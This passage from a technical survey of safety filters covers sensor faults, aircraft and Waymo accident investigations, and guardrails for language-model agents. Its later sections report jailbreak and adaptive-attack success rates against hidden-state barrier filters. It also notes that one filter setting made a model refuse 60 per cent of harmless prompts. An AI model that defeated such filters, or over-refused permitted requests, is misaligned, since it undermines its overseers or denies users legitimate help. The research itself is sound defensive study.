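All three filters prevented every spill, so in this test the smoother function helped the robot finish its task more often but did not make it safer. The training data did affect safety. In a separate test where the robot performed a fixed, unsafe lift, it spilled the sweets in 20 per cent of trials when using a barrier filter trained without the task policy's data. None of these filters has a formal guarantee, because the state, the dynamics and V are all learned.

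### Obstacles that come into view

When a sensor first detects an obstacle, the safety condition for it can take effect abruptly. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, propose two filters that ignore an obstacle until h falls below a sensing range δ. One multiplies the barrier condition by a factor that grows smoothly from 0 to 1 as the obstacle gets closer. But multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which actions satisfy it, so the full condition still applies as soon as the factor is above zero. The other scales the correction itself, so its effect builds up gradually.

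The proof that the safe set is invariant works for any positive δ, however short, because it assumes that the action is unlimited and changes h immediately. Neither assumption holds for the car at the crest, which would have to brake at 15 m/s² to stop within 15 m after a delay of 0.5 s, but can brake at only 6 m/s². The simulations of a ground robot and a drone show that smoother commands are easier to follow, but they don't measure how often the filter fails.

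If obstacles move, the filter also has to predict where they will be. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictive safety filter on a humanoid and a four-legged robot that had to avoid an approaching ball. The filter estimated the velocity of each point in a camera image and assumed it would stay constant over the planning horizon. Both robots turned and stepped aside, and h stayed positive in the representative trial shown for each. The proof requires obstacle edges to move continuously, and the paper offers no formal guarantee for surroundings that change in unknown ways. The camera was overhead, so the trials don't test obstacles that come out from behind something. A bounce would break the constant-velocity assumption.

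Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, deal directly with measurement jumps. Their robot represents its belief about nearby objects by thousands of possible object positions and velocities. This belief changes smoothly between observations and can jump at each new one. The filter must keep the probability that any object is in a danger zone around the robot below a limit τ. If Λ is the expected number of objects in the zone, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the zone is empty is e^(−Λ). The limit is therefore

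Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ)).

To leave room for a jump, the filter enforces a stricter limit, τ − ε, between observations. A new observation can then raise Λ by up to ln(1 + ε/(1 − τ)) without breaking the original limit. For τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, this is about 0.041. A confident detection of a new object in the danger zone raises Λ by about 1, roughly 24 times what the margin allows. The margin therefore covers small revisions to the belief but not an obstacle that suddenly appears at close range. Han and colleagues note that the controller can't in general compensate for such an update. Their filter also doesn't ensure that the robot gets back within the stricter limit before the next observation, so a series of small jumps could use up the margin.

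They simulated each of four tasks 100 times. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, at a risk level of 0.01 in the first task and 0.05 in the others.

| Task | Belief-based filter | Comparison filters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep four moving objects in view | 0% | 31% and 49% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles and moving cylinders | 1% | 19% |
| Avoid cylinders approaching head-on | 0% | 24% |
| Avoid an L-shaped obstacle approaching head-on | 0% | 64% |

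The first task gives the more informative comparison. All the filters there had the same belief, but the comparison filters reduced it to a single estimate for each object, so the difference in results comes from ignoring the uncertainty. With the stricter limit relaxed to 0.2, the belief-based filter failed in 5 per cent of runs. In the other tasks, the comparison filter ignored the obstacles' velocities, which could account for much of the gap. The robot also took longer to reach its goal with the belief-based filter, averaging 4.5 s with the fixed obstacles and moving cylinders, compared with 3.5 s for the comparison filter.

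In a test tank, the filter kept an underwater robot at a safe distance from wooden posts and another robot while an operator steered it towards them at about 0.2 m/s.

### Faulty and compromised sensors

A belief-based filter can average out random noise, but a faulty or compromised sensor may consistently report a false state. Designs that guard against this usually assume that at most s sensors are bad, but make no assumption about which ones.

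Suppose two sensors measure the gap in front of the car, and at most one of them is wrong. One reads 30 m and the other 18 m. The filter can't determine which is right, but it can choose an action that is safe for both gaps, which here means braking for the shorter one, the *worst-case estimate*. With a third sensor and still at most one wrong, at least two must be right, so the filter can use the reading that two of them share.

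The same reasoning applies when sensors measure different parts of the state. A system is *s-sparse observable* if its state can still be determined after removing any s sensors. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proves safety with up to s compromised sensors if the system is 2s-sparse observable. The condition uses 2s because two plausible states, each contradicting at most s sensors, together contradict at most 2s. The remaining sensors agree with both states and are enough to determine the state, so the two must be the same. When every sensor measures the same quantity, the condition requires 2s + 1 sensors, or five to tolerate two bad ones.

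If the system is only s-sparse observable, three sensors are enough to tolerate two bad ones, but several states may be plausible. The theorem then guarantees safety only if the filter can always find an action that is safe for every plausible state, which is difficult to check in advance. For example, if one altimeter puts a drone just above the floor and another puts it just below the ceiling, the drone would have to climb and descend at the same time.

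For linear systems, some of this work can be done before the system runs. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions for a safe set that stays valid under every possible attack on the sensors, again assuming sparse observability. The number of combinations can become a problem at run time, since three compromised sensors out of ten could be any of 120 groups. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) avoids building the full set of plausible states by using a simpler condition that covers all of them. As a result, the filter is more cautious and changes the proposed action more than it would under the exact condition.

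Other designs use a *plausibility check*, which discards sensors that contradict each other. The system in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) estimates the state separately from each sensor and removes the sensors whose estimates conflict. It then relies on one of the remaining sensors, whose error has a known bound, so at least one trustworthy sensor must remain after the check.

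*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) combines both ideas. The designer lists the possible fault patterns, each a group of sensors that might fail together. For each pattern, the filter estimates the state without that group, then looks for an action that is safe for all the estimates. If no such action exists, it compares the estimates in pairs, using a further estimate for each pair that leaves out both groups. Five patterns require 5 estimators plus 10 for the pairs. The filter tolerates any one listed pattern, however many sensors it contains, as long as the remaining sensors can still determine the state.

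All these guarantees depend on s or on the list of patterns. Extra sensors of the same type help against independent faults, but fog or a shared software error can affect all of them at once. The number of bad sensors then exceeds s, and the readings may still agree.

### Chosen disturbances and rare events

A filter's failure rate in use depends on how often each kind of disturbance occurs and how often the filter fails when it does. A laboratory test estimates only the second, and only for the disturbances the experimenters chose. Suppose a drone's filter never fails in the kinds of wind it was tested in, but one flight in 10,000 encounters a different kind of gust, and the filter fails in half of those flights. The drone would then crash once in 20,000 flights, and repeating the original test would never reveal this.

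A run of successes does not rule out failures, even for the tested disturbance. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is 5 per cent for the 60 trials with the bag of sweets and 3 per cent for 100 simulations. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, with each condition occurring as often in the trials as in use.

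Random trials are even weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for the conditions in which the filter fails. A trained adversary, like the one So and colleagues used to estimate J, searches for such conditions in advance. If it finds none, it may still have missed some.

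## Field record: safety interventions in aircraft and cars

Aircraft and cars in service encounter disturbances that no experimenter chose. After a serious accident, official investigators reconstruct the sensor readings and the software's response.

The Airbus A330 and the Boeing 737 MAX each have a rule-based protection that pushes the nose down when a measured angle passes a threshold. The F-16 fighter's ground collision system and Waymo's driverless cars predict what will happen next, which makes them closer to predictive safety filters.

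### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. Its flight control computers had wrongly calculated that the plane was close to a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the error to within fractions of a second.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The A330's computers lower the nose if this angle exceeds a limit, whatever the pilot is doing. This is a safety filter, but it doesn't search for a safe plan.

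Three separate units supply the angle. For most measurements the computers use the middle value of the three, so one bad unit can't mislead them. The angle of attack needs different treatment because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, after screening them as follows:

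- Every 0.04 s, compare all three readings with their median. If one differs by more than a threshold for over 1 s, ignore that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differs from the median by more than a threshold, store the last good value and use it for 1.2 s.
- When the 1.2 s ends, accept the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 for one sample, without limiting how far it can have moved from the stored value.
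- At all other times, limit how fast the value can change.

The last rule is a smoothness assumption. The true angle changes gradually, so the software limits how fast its own value can change, much as a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. The third rule suspends that limit for one sample because Airbus considered 1.2 s the longest time the aircraft could rely on a stored value while manoeuvring. After that, the computers needed a new one.

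A single short spike did no harm, because it was over before the 1.2 s ended. A lasting error did no harm either, because the computers rejected the unit after 1 s. But they had no protection against two short spikes if the second was present when the 1.2 s ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down with this sequence:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike begins | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
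| 1.2 s later, during the second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | Normal | Normal | Falls gradually from 26° |

The rate limit then made matters worse by slowing the return to the correct value. In the simulation, the second spike outlasted the storage period by only about 0.4 s, but the nose-down command continued for about 1.8 s.

The aircraft's sensors provided enough information to avoid this. Sensors 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so the median stayed close to the true angle. Three sensors are enough to tolerate one faulty one, as in the laboratory defences, but the software stopped using the third sensor as a check when that check was needed.

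Two protective functions responded to the false 26° value, one moving the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 s before returning to its cruising height of 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, a second one lowered the nose to 3.5° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

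The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

A larger sensor error would have caused a gentler dive. If the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a backup mode that lacks the 4° function. With sensor 2 at 2.3°, that would have required a spike of about 58° rather than the actual spike of 50.6°. Testing only the largest possible errors could therefore have missed the worst case.

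### How the fault escaped testing

Airbus had revised the screening rules after a test flight in December 1991, when an earlier version rejected the correct left-hand sensor because both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong. The changes included adding the 1.2 s storage period. Airbus's safety analysis found one way for false data to cause a pitch-down, the simultaneous failure of two units, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. It concluded that no single unit could cause a pitch-down.

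The faulty unit sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so a different quantity could be labelled as angle of attack. ATSB couldn't determine what triggered the mislabelling. The manufacturer's list of possible failures didn't include it, and the unit's own tests didn't detect it. ATSB advised designers to examine how a system handles different input values in each mode, particularly during transitions between modes.

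By the end of 2009, A330s and similar A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one such accident. That is about 3.6 per 100 million hours, within the range that certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity. But one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in a billion hours to 1 in 5 million, and the upper end is outside the permitted range.

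Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued its first remedy, a procedure telling crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 s, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

Airbus then redesigned the software. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but has no storage period. It checks all three sensors for consistency, and if one oscillates, it ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. According to ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects the calculation.

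### A steady error and an abrupt one

The Boeing 737 MAX had a fixed-rule system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor measured too high an angle of attack. Bad sensor readings led to two crashes within five months, though the errors developed differently in each crash.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Keneally's *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (2019) recounts that the left sensor, fitted the day before, had a 21° bias that nobody detected after installation. A repair company had miscalibrated the sensor while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

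A limit on the rate of change can't detect a steady bias. If a sensor always reads 21° too high, its reading changes exactly as fast as the true angle, so the signal looks smooth. Comparing it with the sensor on the other side of the aircraft would reveal the error at once. The Lion Air MAX was supposed to alert its pilots to such a disagreement, but investigators found that the alert didn't work (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

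When the two sensors disagree, a system that is allowed to stop intervening can do so and warn the crew without identifying which sensor is wrong, but it then no longer protects against a real stall.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the error appeared suddenly. The left and right readings diverged ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to the Aviation Safety Network. All 157 people on board died.

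A rate check could have detected the start of this error, but the software would have had to store the result, because the rate of change looks normal again once a false reading settles at a new value. The A330's rule of rejecting a unit after 1 s of disagreement covers both the initial change and the settled reading, as long as the error exceeds the threshold and two other sensors are correct.

Investigators still disagree about why the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft gave false readings. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems in the aircraft. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. It also objected that the Ethiopian report left out the supporting evidence it had supplied. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, US and French investigators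 believed the report had disregarded flight recorder data, and some of those involved gave more weight to the pilots' performance than the report did.

A fixed rule that depends on one sensor is vulnerable to both electrical faults and bird strikes. Better manufacturing or maintenance can reduce electrical faults, but it can't stop a bird from hitting the sensor.

### The F-16's ground collision system

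The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. Its one fixed fallback policy is to roll until the wings are level, then pull up. The system repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow if it began now, and compares the path with a stored map of terrain heights. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

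The smallest clearance above the terrain during this manoeuvre plays the same role as the car's stopping margin. A terrain map stores heights at separate points, so the clearance needs a buffer for ground that rises between them. This buffer must increase with the terrain's maximum slope.

The US Air Force introduced the system in autumn 2014 and has credited it with a series of saves. Hobbs and colleagues describe one from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called on the student to recover as the student's aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The system took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

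The aircraft descended at an average of over 900 feet per second, so the instructor's three calls took only about four seconds. At that rate, waiting one more second would have used up almost a third of the height left after the recovery.

Despite this, the system has to wait, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly low on purpose. Frequent nuisance interventions, which interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up in time, would disrupt training and give pilots a reason to switch the system off. The designers therefore want it to act later than a competent pilot would but early enough for the automatic manoeuvre to succeed, which leaves little room for model error.

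The design has three main limits:

- The map has to be right. The system can't avoid a mast or building that is missing from it, and an error in the aircraft's estimated position has the same effect as an error in the map.
- The aircraft has to fly as the model predicts. Damage or a loss of engine power could make the real pull-up shallower than the calculated one.
- A safe manoeuvre has to exist. If an aircraft enters a steep dive too close to the ground, no pull-up can save it.

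The May 2016 dive stayed within all three. The pilot lost consciousness suddenly, but the system doesn't need to model the pilot. The aircraft continued to move smoothly, and the terrain matched the map.

### A child steps out in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo's software predicts how other road users will behave. But a prediction based only on the road users in view can't include a child hidden behind a parked vehicle.

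NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts about a Waymo car that hit a student. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), she reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance, although police had initially reported no injuries.

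Waymo puts the impact speed at under 6 mph (10 km/h) in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). It also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so if both figures are right, the Waymo car kept at most 12 per cent of its original energy, whereas the modelled human's car would have kept 68 per cent. Under steady deceleration, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. That difference is 253 for the Waymo car and 93 for the modelled human, who would therefore have braked over little more than a third of the distance. At the 6 m/s² assumed for the car in the earlier examples, the human would have started braking about a third of a second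 later.

The comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it tests only how well they respond once the child appears. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which used Waymo's attentive-driver model to study reconstructed fatal crashes, separates this ability from the ability to avoid entering a conflict. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, argues that the second ability is the relevant one here. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, he thinks the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who would adjust to the chaos of a school drop-off.

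Based on Waymo's figures of 17 mph before braking and 6 mph at impact, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph if it had begun braking at the same distance and just as hard. This estimate assumes steady braking and depends on Waymo's unconfirmed impact speed. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, a distance the car covers in 1.6 s at 17 mph. The estimate doesn't establish that a human driver would have gone slower.

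As with the car at the crest, the surest remedy was to drive more slowly before the child came into view. But allowing for every person who might be hidden on a street full of parked cars can make a car very slow, so designers have to decide which hidden people are likely enough to slow down for.

On 28 January, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation with its notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The investigation centres on whether the car was careful enough before the impact, given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it. NHTSA is also examining how the software behaves in and near school zones, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The notice makes no finding of a defect.

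The NTSB is investigating separately and has not yet determined a probable cause. Both cases were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). In November, NHTSA opened another inquiry, into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

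Waymo has changed its human benchmark. In June, it introduced the Reference Driver, a model developed with the Dutch university TU Delft (Waymo, 2026). The model also reproduces how a person drives in the run-up to a crash, so it could help determine whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

### Failures get investigated, successes rarely do

Accident reports explain how a safety system failed in far more detail than any experiment, but they are poor evidence of how often such systems fail, because investigators choose cases based on the harm caused.

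The unit that failed on Qantas Flight 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier. On 12 September 2006, it produced false stall warnings for about 30 minutes, but the computers filtered out the spikes in its data and the flight path didn't change. The crew switched the unit off. Maintenance staff tested it, found no problem and returned it to service. The ATSB considered it reasonable that nobody investigated further, because the failure of one unit out of three is common and usually harmless.

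The screening's apparent reliability therefore depends on whether one counts flight hours or flights with the fault. It failed on one flight in 28 million hours, but also on one of only three flights on which a unit is known to have produced such spikes. On another of the three, the crew switched the air data off within half a minute. On Flight 72, the computers rejected almost all of the false readings. The three flights are better evidence of how well the software handled the fault, because the flight hours measure how rare the fault was.

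For the ground collision system, the selection favors successes instead. Every activation takes control from a pilot, so successes are easy to notice, and dramatic ones make good videos. But counting saves requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system. There is little doubt if the pilot was unconscious, but if a conscious pilot would have pulled up half a second later, the activation could count as a save or as a nuisance. A list of saves also leaves out crashes in which the system never activated.

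Driverless cars are better documented than most systems, because their sensors log every journey and companies have to report crashes to regulators. The Santa Monica collision was the second recorded contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Crash reports don't include the children who stepped out in front of a Waymo car that stopped in time. Without that number, we can't tell from two contacts how often the software fails when someone suddenly appears.

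Comparisons with human drivers have a similar gap. Waymo's published crash rates include collisions regardless of who was at fault. In 43 per cent of its reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo notes that nobody can yet estimate with high certainty how often human drivers have such minor collisions, many of which probably go unreported.

Recording harmless faults would help, and the ATSB recommended that service records for safety-critical units include every reported problem, not just those that lead to a unit's removal. But it doubted that better records would have prevented the Qantas accident, because the unit's earlier faults were not frequent or unusual enough to stand out.

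## Software agents: filters that assume a continuous internal state

The designer first has to decide what a software agent's state is, whereas a car's state is a short list of quantities such as the gap and the speed.

These agents run on a *language model*, a neural network that generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text is *tool calls*, commands that other programs carry out, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The model is therefore a controller whose actions are pieces of text. Harm occurs outside the model, in files, accounts and inboxes, but a filter usually has access only to the text the agent has read and written. It may also have the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes from that text. This list is a point in a space with over a thousand dimensions, where distances and slopes exist,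 so an engineer can define a barrier function on that space.

### A guardrail that predicts outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* applies reachability to such agents. Its latent state z encodes the agent's recent observations and actions, but it measures safety in the world. The function ℓ(s) gives the distance between the world's true state s and failure. For a shopping agent with a budget, ℓ is the budget minus the cart total. V(z) is again the closest the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible. To judge a single action a, the filter computes

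Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s₊), E[V(z₊)] },

where s₊ and z₊ are the states after the action and E is the average over possible outcomes. If Q is positive, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest Q, which serves as the fallback policy.

This equation contains no slopes, so, like the hybrid filter, it can handle a jump of any size if the prediction is right. One weakness is that it averages over outcomes. If an action has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a V of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to −5, the average is 0.4, so the filter can pass the action even though failure becomes unavoidable one time in ten.

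Nobody can compute V exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so a language model with one billion parameters learns to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator. Training took 66 hours for a driving task and 150 hours for a shopping task. The resulting guardrail can protect different agents without access to their internals. It has no formal guarantee, enforces only the safety rule it learned, and depends on a simulator that reports outcomes reliably.

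### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving task, the agent reads a text description of a car's position and two obstacles, then steers left, right or straight ahead. The car moves at constant speed, so it can't brake. The table shows the results when each system steered the car by itself.

| Steering system | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
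| Learned guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models were not trained on the task, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Comparing the guardrail with the filter that is given the true state is more useful, because it shows that the guardrail did about 8 percentage points worse by working from text.

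The guardrail was better at steering the agent than at monitoring it. It approved 99 per cent of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but also 44 per cent of those from which the policy could not.

A second test used the guardrail as a filter over other agents. The comparison monitor was trained to recognise actions that cause a failure in the next step, and stopped the simulation when it detected one. It had the lowest failure rate, but no more runs reached the goal than without a filter. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, even one that reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered from the start. Because the monitor looked only one step ahead, it detected danger too late for any steering to avoid the crash. The car at the crest also received its warning too late, but its sensor caused the delay.

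In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart of up to ten items under $50 by removing at most five. If all ten items cost $12, removing five leaves $60, so the agent is certain to fail from the start. The guardrail met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without training. Three untrained Llama models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference between seven successes and five.

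In the last task, the guardrail advised a driver played by another language model. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the test measured persuasion rather than the ability to choose a safe action. Successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent when the guardrail intervened against intended actions it judged unsafe. But a correct warning may have no effect when a filter can act only through a person. A more stubborn driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. Successes with this driver rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, but 57.1 per cent of runs still failed.

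### Bank balances and deleted files

A bank balance has a graded margin. Each purchase makes the balance jump, but the filter can read the price before approving the purchase. If the balance is $50 above its minimum, a $30 purchase is safe but a $60 one is not. The filter doesn't need a permanent reserve like the one that protects a robot from unexpected shoves.

A file either exists or doesn't, so the natural choice for ℓ is 1 while it exists and −1 once it is gone. As with the all-or-nothing labels in the robot experiments, V then gives no warning before the agent deletes the last copy. That deletion is also an *irreversible action*, meaning that no later action can undo its effect, so a fallback policy is useless afterwards.

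The filter can still prevent the deletion if it determines before the command runs that Q is −1. A small error in predicting a balance matters only near the limit, but misreading one delete command can lose the file. Counting backup copies would create a graded margin, although a single command may delete several copies at once. The next section covers certificates over discrete states, which don't require a distance to failure.

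### Barrier functions on hidden states

Other filters act inside the model while it writes. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use classifiers of hidden states as barrier functions. They collected responses to harmful requests, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and gave every token's hidden state the label of its whole response. This produced about 2.75 million examples per model. They then trained several small networks h₁, …, h_K to give safe states a score of at least zero.

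The smallest score would have a kink wherever two scores tie. Tran and colleagues avoid this with a smooth approximation,

h(x) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁(x)) + … + e^(−κh_K(x))),

which is never higher than the smallest score. If h is at least zero, every individual score is too.

Let x_t be the hidden state at token t. If any classifier gives x_t a negative score, the filter looks for the movement u closest to the model's own movement, x_t − x_(t−1), that satisfies

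∇h(x_t)·u ≥ −αh(x_t).

The filter then replaces x_t with x_(t−1) + u, and the model continues from there. It computes u with a direct formula, so each correction takes about 2.4 ms, compared with 191 ms for an earlier method that searches for a safe state.

The theorem assumes that h is continuously differentiable, which the choice of networks ensures. It also assumes that the hidden state's movement over one step is locally Lipschitz and close to a straight line at constant speed. Under these assumptions, the safe set is locally invariant, and any violation outside it shrinks exponentially.

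The second assumption is much harder to justify. Consecutive tokens can be very different words, and the theorem doesn't bound how far the hidden state moves between them. The filter also adds no margin for the curvature of h, though the robot near the post needed one even over 0.1 s. It measures the slope at x_t but takes the step from x_(t−1), and this mismatch matters more the farther apart the two states are. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may leave the state outside the safe set. At α = 0.01, their main setting, the theorem guarantees only that a violation shrinks by about 1 per cent per correction, so halving it could take 69 corrections.

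Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. They trained the filter on responses to nine kinds of attack and tested it on harmful requests outside the training set. They also tested it against an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the running filter. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model (parameters) | Nine known attacks, no filter | With filter | Adaptive attack, no filter | With filter |
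|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (9 billion) | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 (1.5 billion) | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The filter stopped almost all the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time or more against three of the four models. The Gemma result also varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

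Detection alone doesn't explain the gains. In tests on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same classifiers only to trigger a fixed change to the hidden state. Known attacks still succeeded 12.5 or 18.2 per cent of the time, depending on the change.

The filter had little effect on three models' scores in a school mathematics test, but Qwen's fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. Raising α to 0.1 on Qwen halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7 per cent, but the model then refused 60 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 28 per cent without the filter.

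In another test on Qwen, 14 classifiers, each trained on one category of harm, together reduced harmful responses from 22.8 to 0.9 per cent with κ = 0.01, but only to 7.6 per cent with κ = 50. The smooth approximation can be lower than the smallest score by as much as ln(14)/κ, which is about 264 at κ = 0.01 and 0.05 at κ = 50. The low κ may therefore have worked partly by adding a large hidden margin that made every correction stronger.

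### A strict margin in an idealised model

A barrier function allows the state to approach the edge of the safe set. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep the state at least ε away from that edge. They model a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, as a system whose state changes continuously. They treat depth in the network as time, so the tokens' vectors change smoothly from the first layer to the last. The safety function h is a threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token.

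The filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows without limit as h approaches ε. One example is

W(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

For ε = 0.1, W is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The filter makes W decay towards its value at a chosen clearance c, so W stays finite and h can't reach ε. The theorem guarantees that h never falls below the lower of its starting value and c.

The filter can change only the first token's vector, which influences the last token through the network. The action therefore appears only in the second derivative of h, just as braking appears only in the second derivative of the gap to an obstacle, so the proof requires a toxicity score that is twice continuously differentiable. Many classifiers produce scores with kinks and would need a smooth substitute, with ε larger than the substitute's greatest error. The first token must also keep its influence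 on the score, a condition that fails wherever the score is flat. The proof also assumes unlimited corrections, continuous updates, and an h that is not falling too fast at the start.

Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a model with two tokens, each moving around a circle. In 150 trials, h never fell below zero with either their filter or an ordinary barrier function. The median closest approach was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one, but h fell below ε in 1.3 per cent of their filter's trials. They suspect the gaps between updates caused this, because the condition becomes very steep near ε, but they didn't test shorter gaps.

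The extra clearance required about 56 times as much control effort. It helped against a small adversarial disturbance, which pushed h below zero in 18 per cent of trials with the clearance and 55 per cent without it. When the disturbance was twice as large, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, which have discrete layers and choose tokens at random.

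### How smooth a transformer is

Both theorems assume that hidden states move smoothly. In a transformer, the main obstacle to this smoothness is *self-attention*, the operation that lets tokens influence one another. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors, and a function called softmax makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1.

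Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a simple case, each of N tokens is a single number and the token of interest is zero. All its weights are then 1/N, so its output is the average of the inputs. If it moves slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards some tokens and away from others. The slope of its output is

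a·Var(x) + 1/N,

where a is a constant of the network and Var(x) is the variance of the inputs. With a = 1 and inputs 0, R and −R, the slope is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and about 6,667 for R = 100. No finite constant covers every R.

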